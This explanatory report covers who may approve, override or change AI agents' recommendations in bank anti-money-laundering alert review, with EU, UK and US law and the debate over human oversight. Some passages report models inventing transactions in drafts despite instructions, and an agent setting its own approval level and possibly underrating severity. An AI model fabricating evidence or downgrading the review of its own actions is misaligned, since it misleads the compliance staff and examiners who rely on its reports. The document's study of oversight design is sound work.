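# Human authority levels for AI-assisted compliance decisions: who may approve, override or change what

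## How an automated flag becomes a compliance decision

Banks and many other financial firms must watch their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering and related crimes and report any suspicions to the authorities. In the United States, they file a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. British banks report to the National Crime Agency. FinCEN counted 2,751,694 SARs for 2019 from 12,148 institutions, ten of which filed nearly half the total, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020).

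Banks don't have enough staff to review every transaction, so they use software that issues an alert when a customer or payment needs review. People then decide what to do about each alert, increasingly on the advice of an AI agent, a program built on a large language model that can look up records and carry out several steps before returning a result. Firms divide these decisions among their employees. For example, a junior employee might be allowed to close one kind of alert alone but need a senior employee's approval to close another, and neither might be allowed to change the software. A role's authority level is the set of decisions that a person in that role may make without anyone else's approval.

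### From alert to report

A hypothetical restaurant deposits its cash takings several times a week. In June the deposits rise, and five are between $9,000 and $10,000. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and people sometimes split their cash into smaller deposits to avoid that report, a practice known as structuring. The bank's monitoring system has a rule for this pattern, which produces an alert.

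Rules of this kind can be crude. US bank examiners work from a manual by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the supervisors' joint body. The manual's chapter on suspicious activity, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, gives the example of a filter that flags only more than $10,000 of cash in a day and therefore misses deposits just under that amount. A tighter filter would catch this restaurant, along with many others. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems*, a review by Nie, Liu and Wang (2025), reports that false positives often make up more than 95 per cent of the alerts from rule-based systems.

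An alert is weak evidence, and US supervisors treat it that way. A bank normally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) after it detects suspicious activity. Under FFIEC guidance, that period starts only once a review has found the activity suspicious, not when the software flags it.

An analyst is the first employee to review an alert. Under older systems, the analyst received little more than the alert itself and had to collect the account history, identity documents, earlier alerts and information about the other parties to the payments from separate databases. An AI agent can now do much of that collecting. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes one design. A search program first gathers evidence from the alert's trigger, the surrounding transactions, the customer's profile, the bank's own policies and similar past cases. The language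 model must then recommend dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert, and give a rationale that cites a piece of this evidence for each important claim and lists missing or contradicting evidence separately. Finally, the system alters a fact, for instance by removing one high-risk counterparty, and checks whether the recommendation and its reasons change as they should.

For the restaurant, the summary might note that takings also rose last June, that a terrace opened in May, and that the five deposits match weekend trade, and then recommend closing the alert. The analyst reads the summary and records a disposition, the outcome of the alert. The analyst can close the alert, which ends the matter, or escalate it to a case, which an investigator examines more closely. Banks often call these two stages Level 1 and Level 2. The investigator sends the findings, with a recommendation on whether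 to file, to a final decision-maker, who may be one person or a committee. That authority usually starts with the compliance officer, who is accountable for the whole programme and decides the harder cases or delegates them. If a report is warranted, the bank writes the narrative and files the SAR. It then keeps monitoring the account and files again if the activity continues.

FinCEN and the banks disagree about how much labour this takes. FinCEN traditionally allowed one hour to produce, file and store each SAR, according to Sidley's *FinCEN Looks to Financial Industry for Comment on Burden Imposed* (2020). When FinCEN counted more of the work and reached 1.98 hours, the banks' trade bodies objected in SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN* that a SAR also requires an investigation, a second review and a set of approvals. Neither side provided much information about the early stages. FinCEN lacked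 the information to estimate the work of running the monitoring system, reviewing alerts and turning alerts into cases, so it left these stages out of its 2020 estimate, according to Crowell's *FinCEN’s Suspicious Activity Report Renewal Notice Seeks Public Comment*. Most alerts end at these stages, where banks are now installing AI agents.

### The people who check the people

Two more roles are outside this path. One is the independent tester, an internal auditor or outside reviewer who tests the programme but does not run it. An analyst with 200 alerts waiting has a reason to find the next one harmless, and a compliance officer has a reason to believe the analysts are doing well. The tester has no queue to clear and can check whether the reasons given in closed files are sound.

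The examiner works for the supervisory authority and inspects the firm from outside. Examiners read individual filing decisions as samples of the firm's process, not to decide each alert again. FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners not to criticise a bank that followed its established procedure and decided against filing, unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. Among other things, examiners want to know whether the compliance officer has real authority to change things or holds it in name only, according to *FFIEC BSA/AML Examination Manual Explained*, a guide by the software vendor Sanction Scanner.

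### Approving, overriding and changing the rule

When a recommendation appears on the screen, an employee can do three things, and most of what follows about authority depends on distinguishing them.

Approving means accepting the system's recommendation so that it takes effect. For example, an analyst agrees that a restaurant's June deposits look like summer trade and closes the alert.

An analyst who overrides a recommendation decides one case against it and leaves the system unchanged. For example, the agent might recommend closing the restaurant's alert, but the analyst escalates it because she walks past every day and knows that the terrace has been shut since the first week of June. If the same pattern appears in July, the system will treat it the same way, and someone will have to decide again. An analyst can also override the agent by closing a case it would have escalated, which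 is riskier because it removes the case from further review.

A rule change, such as a new cash threshold, a retrained model or a different instruction to the AI agent, alters how the system handles future cases. It affects customers nobody had in mind when making it. For this reason, FFIEC expects banks to restrict access to their monitoring systems and generally to have the compliance officer or senior management approve changes. Change control is the usual name for the procedure of proposing a change, testing it, getting approval from someone other than its author, installing it and recording it.

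*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from a group around the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, sorts the actions an agent might take into twelve classes by how hard each is to undo. Recommending a disposition is fully reversible, while closing a case is only partly so. Filing a SAR is irreversible and has legal effect. Changes to permissions or to software in live use are also irreversible, and they amplify other risks. The grades are based on the drafters' judgement and have not been measured, but they rightly rank a rule change well above a decision on a single case.

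People most easily confuse a rule change with an override when they use the exemption list, which contains customers or matches whose alerts the system closes or suppresses automatically. Suppose the restaurant has produced an alert three months running, the analyst has found nothing each time, and the analyst now chooses an on-screen option to stop alerts of this type for this customer. A decision that disposes of cases no one has looked at yet is a rule change, so this exemption is one, even though it resembles an override because it concerns one customer and takes a click inside one case. If the restaurant then changes hands and the new owner starts passing someone else's cash through the till, the deposits will match the rule, but the list will suppress the alert and no analyst will get the chance to approve or override anything. A bank that lets analysts add exemptions on their own has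 given them an authority that its organisation chart probably reserves for someone senior.

AI agents add two more ways to do the same thing by accident. One is the agent's instructions, where a sentence such as "treat seasonal rises in restaurant cash as normal" works like a threshold. The other is the agent's memory. The design by Torres and colleagues retrieves past cases and their dispositions as evidence for new ones. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a report-drafting system that feeds investigators' corrections back into its drafting. Once a system reuses dispositions, each override changes it slightly. A run of similar overrides could shift its later recommendations without anyone proposing a rule change, and there would be no change record to inspect.

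### What AI agents do now

Older monitoring systems only produced alerts. A rule gives the same result for the same transactions, and anyone with access can read its threshold, but the analyst has to work out what the alert means. An AI agent starts work after the alert and recommends a disposition, with an argument to support it. Approval in the sense used here hardly existed before such agents, because there was no recommended disposition to approve.

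The agent's steps are also less fixed. *AMLAgent*, the tracing program in *AMLBench* (2026), follows stolen or laundered funds across a blockchain. Its language model chooses a query, uses the results to choose the next one, and stops when it has a valid result to submit. Blockchain tracing is a different job from reviewing bank alerts, but this process shows why a reviewer of an agent's work has to check which records it looked at as well as what it concluded.

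Vendors and banks mostly say that their agents make recommendations and people make the decisions. The software company FIS began selling such an agent to US banks in October 2026. The agent links each statement to a source record, and no case closes without an analyst's explicit confirmation, according to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026). Starling Bank in Britain may have gone further. Its agent investigates an alert and issues a decision within 17 seconds, and The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026) notes that the bank has not disclosed how far people review those decisions. An outsider cannot tell from the article whether a Starling analyst approves each closure, samples them afterwards or sees only the escalations.

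Hsu and colleagues distinguish an agent whose every material action a person approves from one that handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. They base this distinction on behaviour, so if the logs show that people accept by reflex, a required click does not support the claim that they approve each action.

Most of the published results for these agents concern time. Amalgamated Bank, which helped design the FIS product, projected before live use that it would cut Level 1 review time by more than 90 per cent. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, reports that agents halve the time its staff need to research alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). According to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, the consultancy McKinsey has seen banks save more than 40 per cent of human processing time and found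 the agents' reports more complete than analysts' own when measured against a checklist. None of these figures measures how often the agents reach wrong conclusions, which can happen even when a report is complete.

The research papers do count errors, but on smaller and more artificial material. On synthetic data, the system of Torres and colleagues scored 0.98 for citation validity but only 0.62 for escalations on the F1 measure, which combines the share of its escalations that were right with the share of true cases it caught (1 would be perfect). When Naik and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 raw case data, the models invented interactions and transactions even after being told to add nothing, and checking the drafts used up the time saved. Those models are now several generations old, so the rate of invention may well have fallen.

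*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested something closer to an override, though by a machine and on fraud cases. An agent investigated 60 cases that a conventional classifier had already scored. It disagreed with the classifier eight times and was right in two of them. It reached 39 correct verdicts overall, compared with 43 for the classifier alone. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that a second, more articulate opinion improves on the first.

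### Two errors, one of them hidden

A reviewer can mistakenly escalate a harmless alert, which creates unnecessary work, or close one that should have been escalated or reported. At a hypothetical bank with 10,000 alerts a month, 300 deserve a report, and the AI agent recommends closing 9,000 and escalating 1,000.

| Invented bank, one month | Deserves a report | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
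| AI recommends closing | 60 | 8,940 | 9,000 |
| AI recommends escalating | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The bank will soon find out about the 760 cases that were escalated needlessly, because an investigator opens each one, finds nothing, and may complain. Managers can also measure the hours spent and the resulting backlog.

If the analysts approve the agent's recommendations, the 60 alerts that should have been kept leave the queue along with 8,940 others that look much the same. No later stage reviews closed alerts, and a customer who was not reported will not complain. A real bank could not fill in the top row of the table, because it would know that it had closed 9,000 alerts but not how many it should have kept.

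A manager who sees only the needless escalations will want fewer of them, and the easiest way to get fewer is to close more alerts without escalating them. The FFIEC's examination procedures warn banks against a related temptation, which is to set the volume of alerts and investigations solely to fit the staff they have.

A wrong closure is sometimes discovered later. The same customer may trigger the rule again and meet a more suspicious analyst, or a grand jury subpoena may arrive, which according to FFIEC should prompt the bank to review that customer's account. Both depend on luck, and the subpoena comes only after the police have found the crime by other means. To look for wrong closures deliberately, a tester can reopen a sample of closed alerts, but the sample has to be large. With one wrong closure in every 150, a tester who pulled 100 of the invented bank's closed files at random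 would find none of the 60 about half the time.

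## What laws and supervisors say about who decides

The laws of the EU, the UK and the US do not require a person to approve every alert closure. European and British rules on automated decisions mainly protect people from decisions that harm them, and closing an alert does not harm the customer. American rules require a bank to run a working compliance programme but mostly let the bank decide who does what. The law therefore gives an innocent customer some protection against losing an account through an automated decision, but gives the public very little protection against wrongly closed alerts, such as the invented bank's 60. It also forbids everyone in the firm from taking a few decisions, such as releasing a sanctioned person's money.

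### The EU's list of decisions that need a person

The most specific text is the European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (2024/1624). It is binding, but it applies only from 10 July 2027, according to the criminal-law journal eucrim. Article 76(5) lets banks adopt decisions resulting from automated processes, including AI systems, on three conditions. The system may use only data that the bank gathered through customer due diligence, the checks on who customers are and what they do. Some decisions need "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision". The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where it concerns a report of suspicion.

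The human intervention requirement covers a short list of decisions. For the hypothetical restaurant with the rising cash deposits, it would work like this:

| Decision about the restaurant | Does Article 76(5) require a person to intervene? |
|---|---|
| Refuse it an account, or end the relationship | Yes |
| Apply heavier or lighter checks to it | Yes |
| Add it to an exemption list | Arguably, if this reduces monitoring |
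| Hold one payment from its existing account | No, the list covers only "occasional" transactions |
| Close one alert | No |
| Report it to the authorities | No |

An occasional transaction is one for somebody who has no continuing relationship with the bank, so the list does not cover a payment from the restaurant's own account. The answer for the exemption list depends on Article 20 of the same regulation, which counts ongoing monitoring as a due diligence measure. If an AI agent suppresses a customer's future alerts, the bank is arguably monitoring that customer less, so a person would have to intervene. No court has tested that reading because the article does not yet apply.

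Under a separate provision, Article 69(6), the compliance officer sends reports to the national financial intelligence unit (FIU), the public body that receives them. The article does not specify who, or what, must first decide that a report is due. It requires the firm to assess a customer's activity against "any relevant fact and information known to them", so an agent that looks only at the alert and ignores the bank's other files would put the firm at risk of breaching this requirement. Firms must also protect the compliance officer and other employees who do this work from retaliation, which should help analysts whose escalations annoy account managers.

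Banks have had to follow Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) since May 2018, and it will continue to apply alongside the new regulation from July 2027. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Article 76(5) of the new regulation appears to provide that legal authorisation for money-laundering checks.

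Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends largely on the word "solely". According to Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, a decision falls outside the article if a person has the power to review the machine's result on the merits and change it, and actually uses that power. An employee with no decision-making competence doesn't count, nor does someone who only programmed the software or helped train it. In non-binding guidelines adopted in 2018, the European data protection authorities similarly expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

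The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, when it held that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA could itself be an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to deal with somebody. The agency and the lender were separate companies, so the ruling doesn't apply directly to a bank that uses its own agent. But if analysts nearly always follow the agent's advice to end a relationship, a customer could argue that the agent made the decision and the analyst only recorded it.

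No binding text defines "meaningful". The Dutch data protection authority (AP) published *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft tool to help firms work out when human intervention could count as meaningful. It draws on guidelines, scientific literature, some court decisions and AP staff's experience, and it quotes scholars who complained that precedents were scarce. Financial supervisors use the same word. In *The Role of Technology in Enhancing Financial Crime Prevention*, the Maltese supervisor (MFSA) expects firms to understand how their AI systems work, what the systems can't do, and which safeguards "meaningful human oversight" needs.

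### Whether the AI Act covers money-laundering monitoring

The EU's AI Act (2024/1689) has the most detailed rules on human oversight, in Articles 14 and 26. Both are binding law, but their start has been postponed. Article 14 requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that the person overseeing each system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. It also requires a second approval, though for a use very different from compliance decisions. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

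Article 26 requires firms that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. A bank that let its analysts accept an agent's recommendations but not reject them would have great difficulty meeting that standard.

Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems, and those that monitor for money laundering probably don't qualify. Annex III to the Act lists the high-risk uses. In finance these include scoring individuals' creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, and pricing life and health insurance. The list doesn't mention anti-money-laundering systems, as the British banks' trade body UK Finance also notes. Some commentary classes them as high-risk, but the classification depends on the annex, and the Act's other route to high-risk status is for AI in regulated products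 such as machinery. But if a customer's money-laundering score also fed into a lending decision, the bank would find it much harder to argue that the system was outside the list.

The laws use four terms for human involvement, and their wording does not make clear whether these set different standards. The AI Act requires "human oversight", and the GDPR gives a right to "human intervention". The Anti-Money Laundering Regulation requires "meaningful human intervention" for the decisions in the table, but "adequate human oversight" before firms may share AI-generated information with one another. *Combatting financial crime with AI* (2026), Brewczyńska's article in the *New Journal of European Criminal Law*, finds little sign that the drafters of the AI Act and of the new money-laundering rules coordinated their work. It identifies confusion over which terms to use for human oversight, what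 counts as an AI system and how to determine its risks.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), binding since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The regulation also softened the duty concerning staff's understanding of AI, which does cover monitoring systems because it applies to AI of every risk class. Firms must take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

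### The UK's test of "meaningful human involvement"

British law now has its own version of the GDPR test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions have been binding since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A firm judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. That could matter to a bank, since a customer risk score is a profile.

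The Act also made solely automated decisions easier to justify. For decisions that don't use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, a firm may rely on most of the usual legal grounds if it tells the person about the decision, lets them make representations and contest it, and provides human intervention on request. A bank therefore risks less than before by admitting that a machine made the decision. Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

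The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had already set out a working standard in its AI guidance, written under the earlier law. Reviewers should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. Routinely accepting recommendations doesn't count as review. The guidance doesn't bind courts, but a bank could apply it to an analyst's daily work. For example, an analyst who sees only the agent's summary hasn't considered the input data, even if they have formal authority to reject the recommendation.

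British criminal law places the duty to report suspected money laundering on individuals. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank employee who knows or suspects that somebody is laundering money, or has reasonable grounds to, must disclose it, normally to the firm's nominated officer. That officer must then report to the National Crime Agency if the internal report gives the officer the same grounds. Either person can go to prison for failing to do so. So an analyst who becomes suspicious while reading a file can't safely drop the matter just because the AI agent recommended closing it. But the duty starts only once somebody has grounds for suspicion, and an employee can't form any from an alert that the agent closes before anyone sees it.

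### No US rule puts a person at every alert

Binding American rules don't require a human to review each alert, although software vendors often assert that regulators do. Under the Bank Secrecy Act regulations, a bank must file a SAR on transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve crime or evade the Act's requirements. The duty falls on the bank, and the rule doesn't specify which employee must decide.

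The rule on compliance programmes is no more specific about alerts. In the background to a proposed reform, FinCEN (2026) lists what a bank currently needs: internal controls, independent testing, training for the appropriate staff, and one or more individuals responsible for day-to-day compliance. A bank must therefore have a compliance officer, but has wide freedom to decide what that officer delegates to an analyst, a committee or software.

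Vendors may be confusing the rules with common practice. The examiners' manual describes analysts, investigators and final decision-makers because most banks have them. But if a bank's own written procedures require an analyst to review every alert, an examiner can cite the bank for not following them. A bank that drops the analyst still carries the legal risk. If its AI agent retrieved records that gave reason to suspect a customer and then closed the alert, the bank could hardly defend itself by saying that no employee had read them.

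No rule requires a bank to document a decision not to file a SAR, as FinCEN and the banking regulators confirmed in an October 2025 FAQ. This saves work on thousands of harmless cases, but it also means a bank can lawfully keep very little that would help a tester find a wrongly closed alert a year later.

### What examiners and testers may second-guess

The FFIEC manual's instruction to leave most individual filing decisions alone is guidance, not law. A statute, which takes precedence, requires a federal banking regulator to issue a cease-and-desist order if a bank has failed to establish and maintain a proper programme, or has failed to correct a problem with the programme that the regulator had already reported to the bank.

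FinCEN has proposed narrowing this power. According to the fact sheet published with the proposal on 7 April, *Proposed Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution AML/CFT Programs* (2026), examiners and auditors should not substitute their subjective judgment for a firm's own risk-based and reasonably designed programme. The proposal separates "establishing" a programme, which means designing it and keeping it current, from "maintaining" it, which means carrying it out. If a bank has established its programme properly, FinCEN generally wouldn't take enforcement action, and the banking regulators generally wouldn't take significant supervisory action, unless the bank significantly or systemically failed to maintain it.

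The banking regulators would also have to give FinCEN's director at least 30 days' notice before a significant action, except in urgent cases. The director would then consider, among other things, whether the bank uses innovative tools, such as AI, that show its programme to be effective. So a bank might get some credit for using an AI agent, but only if it can show that the agent works.

Banks have asked for something like this for years. FinCEN received 111 comments when it asked about programme effectiveness in 2020, and it says they included complaints that unclear or inconsistent expectations from examiners made it hard to decide where to put resources. A bank that fears criticism for each missed report has a reason to file on almost anything, which makes the useful reports harder to find.

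The proposal is harder to defend where it limits the independent tester. Under the fact sheet's terms, the tester would use objective criteria to judge whether the bank had established, implemented and resourced its programme, and would still have to be truly independent of the compliance function. Suppose a tester reopens the restaurant's June alert and finds that the agent used the terrace to explain the takings when the terrace was shut. The proposal would not stop the tester from recording that factual error. But if the facts are right and the tester thinks that five deposits just under $10,000 deserved a report, the bank could answer that this is a subjective judgment. Many wrong closures are likely to be open to the same objection, and the tester is one of the few people who ever reads closed files.

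FinCEN had not issued a final rule when comments closed on 9 June 2026, so none of this was binding then. The existing programme rules and the manual govern examinations unless a final rule replaces them, so a bank should check the Federal Register for a final rule before relying on the new limits. The federal banking regulators also planned matching proposals for the banks they supervise.

### Decisions that nobody inside the firm may override

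Some decisions belong to the state, and no one in the firm can make them. The clearest case is a true sanctions match. Banks screen customers and payments against government lists of people and organisations whose property they must freeze. If the restaurant's new owner turns out to be on the US list, the bank must block the account and, within ten business days, report it to the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). After that, no one at the bank, including the chief executive, can release the money without a licence. OFAC publishes general licences that cover classes of transaction, and issues specific licences to applicants case by case. British and EU sanctions law is also binding and works in much the same way, with licences or authorisations from a government body.

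The firm decides whether a sanctions match is true. Most screening alerts arise because two people have similar names, and an analyst can often dismiss one in a minute by comparing dates of birth and addresses. A bank can't overrule a sanctions freeze, but if an analyst or an AI agent wrongly labels a true match as false, the effect is the same, and the bank can face civil penalties under US law even if it didn't know it was dealing with a sanctioned person. A firm could reasonably let a junior employee dismiss a match with a different birth year but require a senior employee to dismiss one that differs only in spelling.

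A firm also cannot always decide alone whether a suspicious transaction goes ahead. Under Article 71 of the European Union's regulation, a bank that suspects a transaction must hold it until it has reported to the FIU and followed any instructions. If three working days pass without an instruction to the contrary, the bank may go ahead after assessing the risks. If holding the transaction is impossible or would tip off the people under suspicion, the bank may carry it out first and report immediately afterwards. In the UK, a nominated officer who has asked the National Crime Agency for consent to a suspicious transaction must not approve it until the agency agrees or seven working days pass without a refusal. If the agency refuses, the officer must wait a further 31 days, which a court can extend.

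No one at the bank may tell the customer about a report either. All three jurisdictions forbid it, with narrow exceptions for sharing with authorities or within a group. A hurried employee is less likely to break these limits if the bank builds them into its software, for example by disabling the release button until someone enters a licence number, than if it states them only in a policy.

### Whether people can do what the law expects

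Laws that call for human oversight assume that the human can tell when the machine is wrong. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, questioned this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input.

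Green argued that research doesn't support the assumption that people can oversee algorithms the way these policies require. People tend to defer to algorithms when they shouldn't, and they often make the result worse when they override them. Explanations of the algorithm's reasoning don't reliably help. He also concluded that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it lets an agency adopt a faulty algorithm with a clear conscience and blame the front-line employee when it fails.

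His alternative moves the burden from the individual to the institution. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would have to justify doing so and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead.

The strongest reply comes from Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who argued in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person in an automated process may be there for reasons other than catching errors, such as giving the affected person a human hearing, slowing the process down, or making somebody answerable. A reviewer who misses mistakes could still serve those purposes. The argument is weaker for alerts, because a customer who never learns of an alert gets no hearing, and making an analyst answerable for errors that the analyst can't detect is close to what Green criticized.

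Another response accepts Green's evidence but blames the conditions in which people work. Sterz and colleagues (2024) list conditions for effective oversight, including the power to intervene, access to the relevant information and intentions that suit the role. On this view, a policy that merely assigns a person to oversee the AI fails because it doesn't provide these conditions, and one that did might succeed. Green could accept much of this, since he asked institutions to prove that their oversight works and didn't ask them to dismiss the overseers.

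Green's argument also needs some adjustment for banks. Many of the government algorithms in this debate predict what a person will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and the official can't check the prediction at the time. An analyst can check the facts in an AI agent's summary of an alert. If the agent has invented a transaction, it won't appear in the account history. The agent's conclusion that the activity isn't suspicious is much closer to Green's examples, because the bank may never learn whether it was right. Public review would also be hard to apply to banks, since publishing how a bank monitors its customers would help launderers avoid detection. The nearest equivalent would be for an examiner to ask for evidence that the bank's reviewers catch wrongly closed alerts.

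The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) now takes a similar view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a non-binding TechDispatch paper dated 23 September 2025, examines twelve assumptions about oversight that the EDPS considers too optimistic. The EDPS states that it isn't interpreting the law, but the law relies on several of these assumptions.

One condition is that operators have real authority to decide. The EDPS points out that an operator may hold back from overriding a system for fear of the consequences if the system proves right. It describes Poland's employment service, which used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny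 from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff responsible for checking automated welfare debts had targets that rewarded volume, and many processed the notices without proper review. A bank that measures its analysts on alerts closed per hour can create both problems.

The EDPS also says that a decision can still be automated even if a human supervises it. It proposes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the firm should presume the system is operating autonomously and organise its oversight accordingly. A bank that followed this advice would test its agent as if no analyst reviewed its output. That seems the right starting point for closures, where an analyst's approval adds little unless the bank has checked which errors the analyst catches.

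EDPS recommends training reviewers on real examples of the system's failures and, where time allows, asking for their judgment before showing them the system's. It also supports a second approval, either in sequence, where the second person reviews the first one's decision, or in parallel, where neither sees the other's. It favours planting test cases, as airport security does when it projects images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. It is more cautious about checking only a sample, because a sampled decision has already taken effect by the time a reviewer reads it, and errors outside the sample go uncorrected.

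Laux (2023) makes the most ambitious suggestion, which is to design institutions around distrust of the overseers. His six principles include a written justification for using the system, fixed terms or rotation for those who supervise it, decisions by more than one person, and published results from tests of how well the oversight works. A bank could adopt most of these now, for instance by rotating the people who test its closed alerts. It could not fully adopt his principle that those affected must be able to go to court. A customer who doesn't know about a report cannot challenge it, and Article 76(5) expressly denies the right to challenge it even to a customer who does know.

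## How approval and override rights are divided between analysts and officers

The law mostly lets banks decide who may close an alert, so the detail comes from system designers. Several have published proposals that give some decisions to an AI agent and reserve others for staff. They haven't shown that one way of dividing authority catches more crime than another, and some of them sell the software.

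### What the published designs propose

Hsu and colleagues give the most detailed example for alert review. They grade an agent's autonomy in five tiers, which would apply to the restaurant's alert like this:

| Tier | What the agent does | The restaurant's alert |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, but takes no action | The agent summarises the account and the analyst does the rest |
| T1 | Carries out single steps when a person asks for each one | The analyst asks it to draft a note on last June's deposits |
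| T2 | Carries out the whole task, but a person approves every material action | The agent investigates and recommends closing; the analyst decides |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure or meets a set trigger | The agent closes the alert unless, say, it doesn't recognise the pattern |
| T4 | Acts within fixed limits without approval at the time; software blocks anything else | The agent closes the alert and a person hears about it afterwards |

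The alert-triage agent in the example is at T2. It may read case files and transaction histories, look up the bank's policy, draft a narrative and recommend a disposition. It may not close a case, file a suspicious activity report (SAR), freeze an account or contact the customer. An analyst must approve every disposition. The example covers only retail customers and two patterns, structuring and the rapid movement of funds. It excludes terrorist financing, sanctions evasion and complex shell companies. The bank's claim that the agent is reliable lapses after a month, or sooner if the bank changes the model, its tools or its controls. The agent fails if a drafted narrative contains even one invented fact, however good its average performance.

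The worked example clearly separates the agent's authority from the staff's but barely distinguishes one employee's authority from another's. "An analyst" approves every disposition, whether the customer is a restaurant or a government minister. The draft's list of 55 possible controls includes sending high-risk work to senior reviewers and requiring two people for an action, but the example uses neither.

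Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) come closer to ranking people by authority in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, which describes an agent that helps financial firms respond to cyberattacks. The agent carries out reversible look-ups, summaries and triage on its own. An analyst must countersign medium-impact steps, reversible containment measures and draft notifications to regulators. A named person must approve anything severe, hard to reverse, legally binding or likely to affect customers, and must record a justification.

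A bank couldn't copy this table unchanged for money-laundering alerts. Triage in a cybersecurity team often means sorting incidents for further work, so the agent can reasonably do it alone. At a bank, most alerts end at triage. Hsu and colleagues require an analyst's approval at this step, which Fatouros and colleagues leave to the machine.

The cybersecurity paper also shows how hard it can be to assign a level. In its worked example, the agent finds an email that probably impersonates a client and requests a €184,000 transfer. It rates the severity as medium and its own confidence as 0.71, and proposes holding the payment. The system then waits for an analyst's countersignature. Holding a payment affects a customer, so it should require the stricter named approval, but the authors treat the hold as reversible and leave it at the middle level. Their coordinating agent also chooses the level,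 so if it underestimates the severity, a more junior person may review the mistake. The authors propose testing these choices against labelled examples but haven't yet done so.

*The Agentic Oversight Framework*, from the vendor Sardine, presents a third design. Its stated principle is that a human accepts or rejects every recommendation. Sardine compares this to the banks' "four eyes" rule, which usually requires two people, but counts the agent as one of the two. A bank that replaced its first reviewer with the agent would therefore still meet the rule nominally, with only one human reviewer.

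Later in the same document, Sardine says a compliance team that has gained confidence in the agent may let it decide some lower-risk alerts, while an officer reviews a sample. The framework therefore supports both sides of the dispute over whether a person must approve every alert.

Sardine also reports that officers agreed with all of its agent's approvals of customer applications and 90 per cent of its rejections. It concludes that the agent let in no bad actors, but that holds only if the officers were always right. They were double-checking the agent's answers, so its advice may have influenced them. The figures are the vendor's own and concern opening accounts, so they don't measure how often an agent wrongly closes a monitoring alert.

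### What should set the level

MetricStream's *How Much Autonomy Should AI Have in GRC?* (2026), a blog post by another vendor, lists factors a firm should assess before it lets an agent act alone, including the risk of the task, whether the firm can undo the decision, the firm's regulatory exposure and how much error it will tolerate. Two firms could reasonably reach different decisions about whether the same software should act alone.

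Severity is the harm that would follow from a wrong decision. A possible terrorist payment needs a more senior reviewer than an unusual run of restaurant deposits, even if the payment is smaller. A bank can set severity partly in advance, by alert type and customer, without relying on the agent's assessment of the case.

IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media authority, proposes human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. A bank that applied this mechanically would require human approval to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), but might not require it to close an alert, because it can easily reopen one. However, a bank seldom has reason to reopen an alert before the money has gone. A more useful test for requiring approval is whether somebody is likely to reverse the decision in time.

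Decisions differ in whether they affect the customer. A restaurant won't notice if the bank escalates an alert about its account, but it will notice if the bank blocks the account the day before wages are due. The button that escalates an alert therefore shouldn't also restrict the account.

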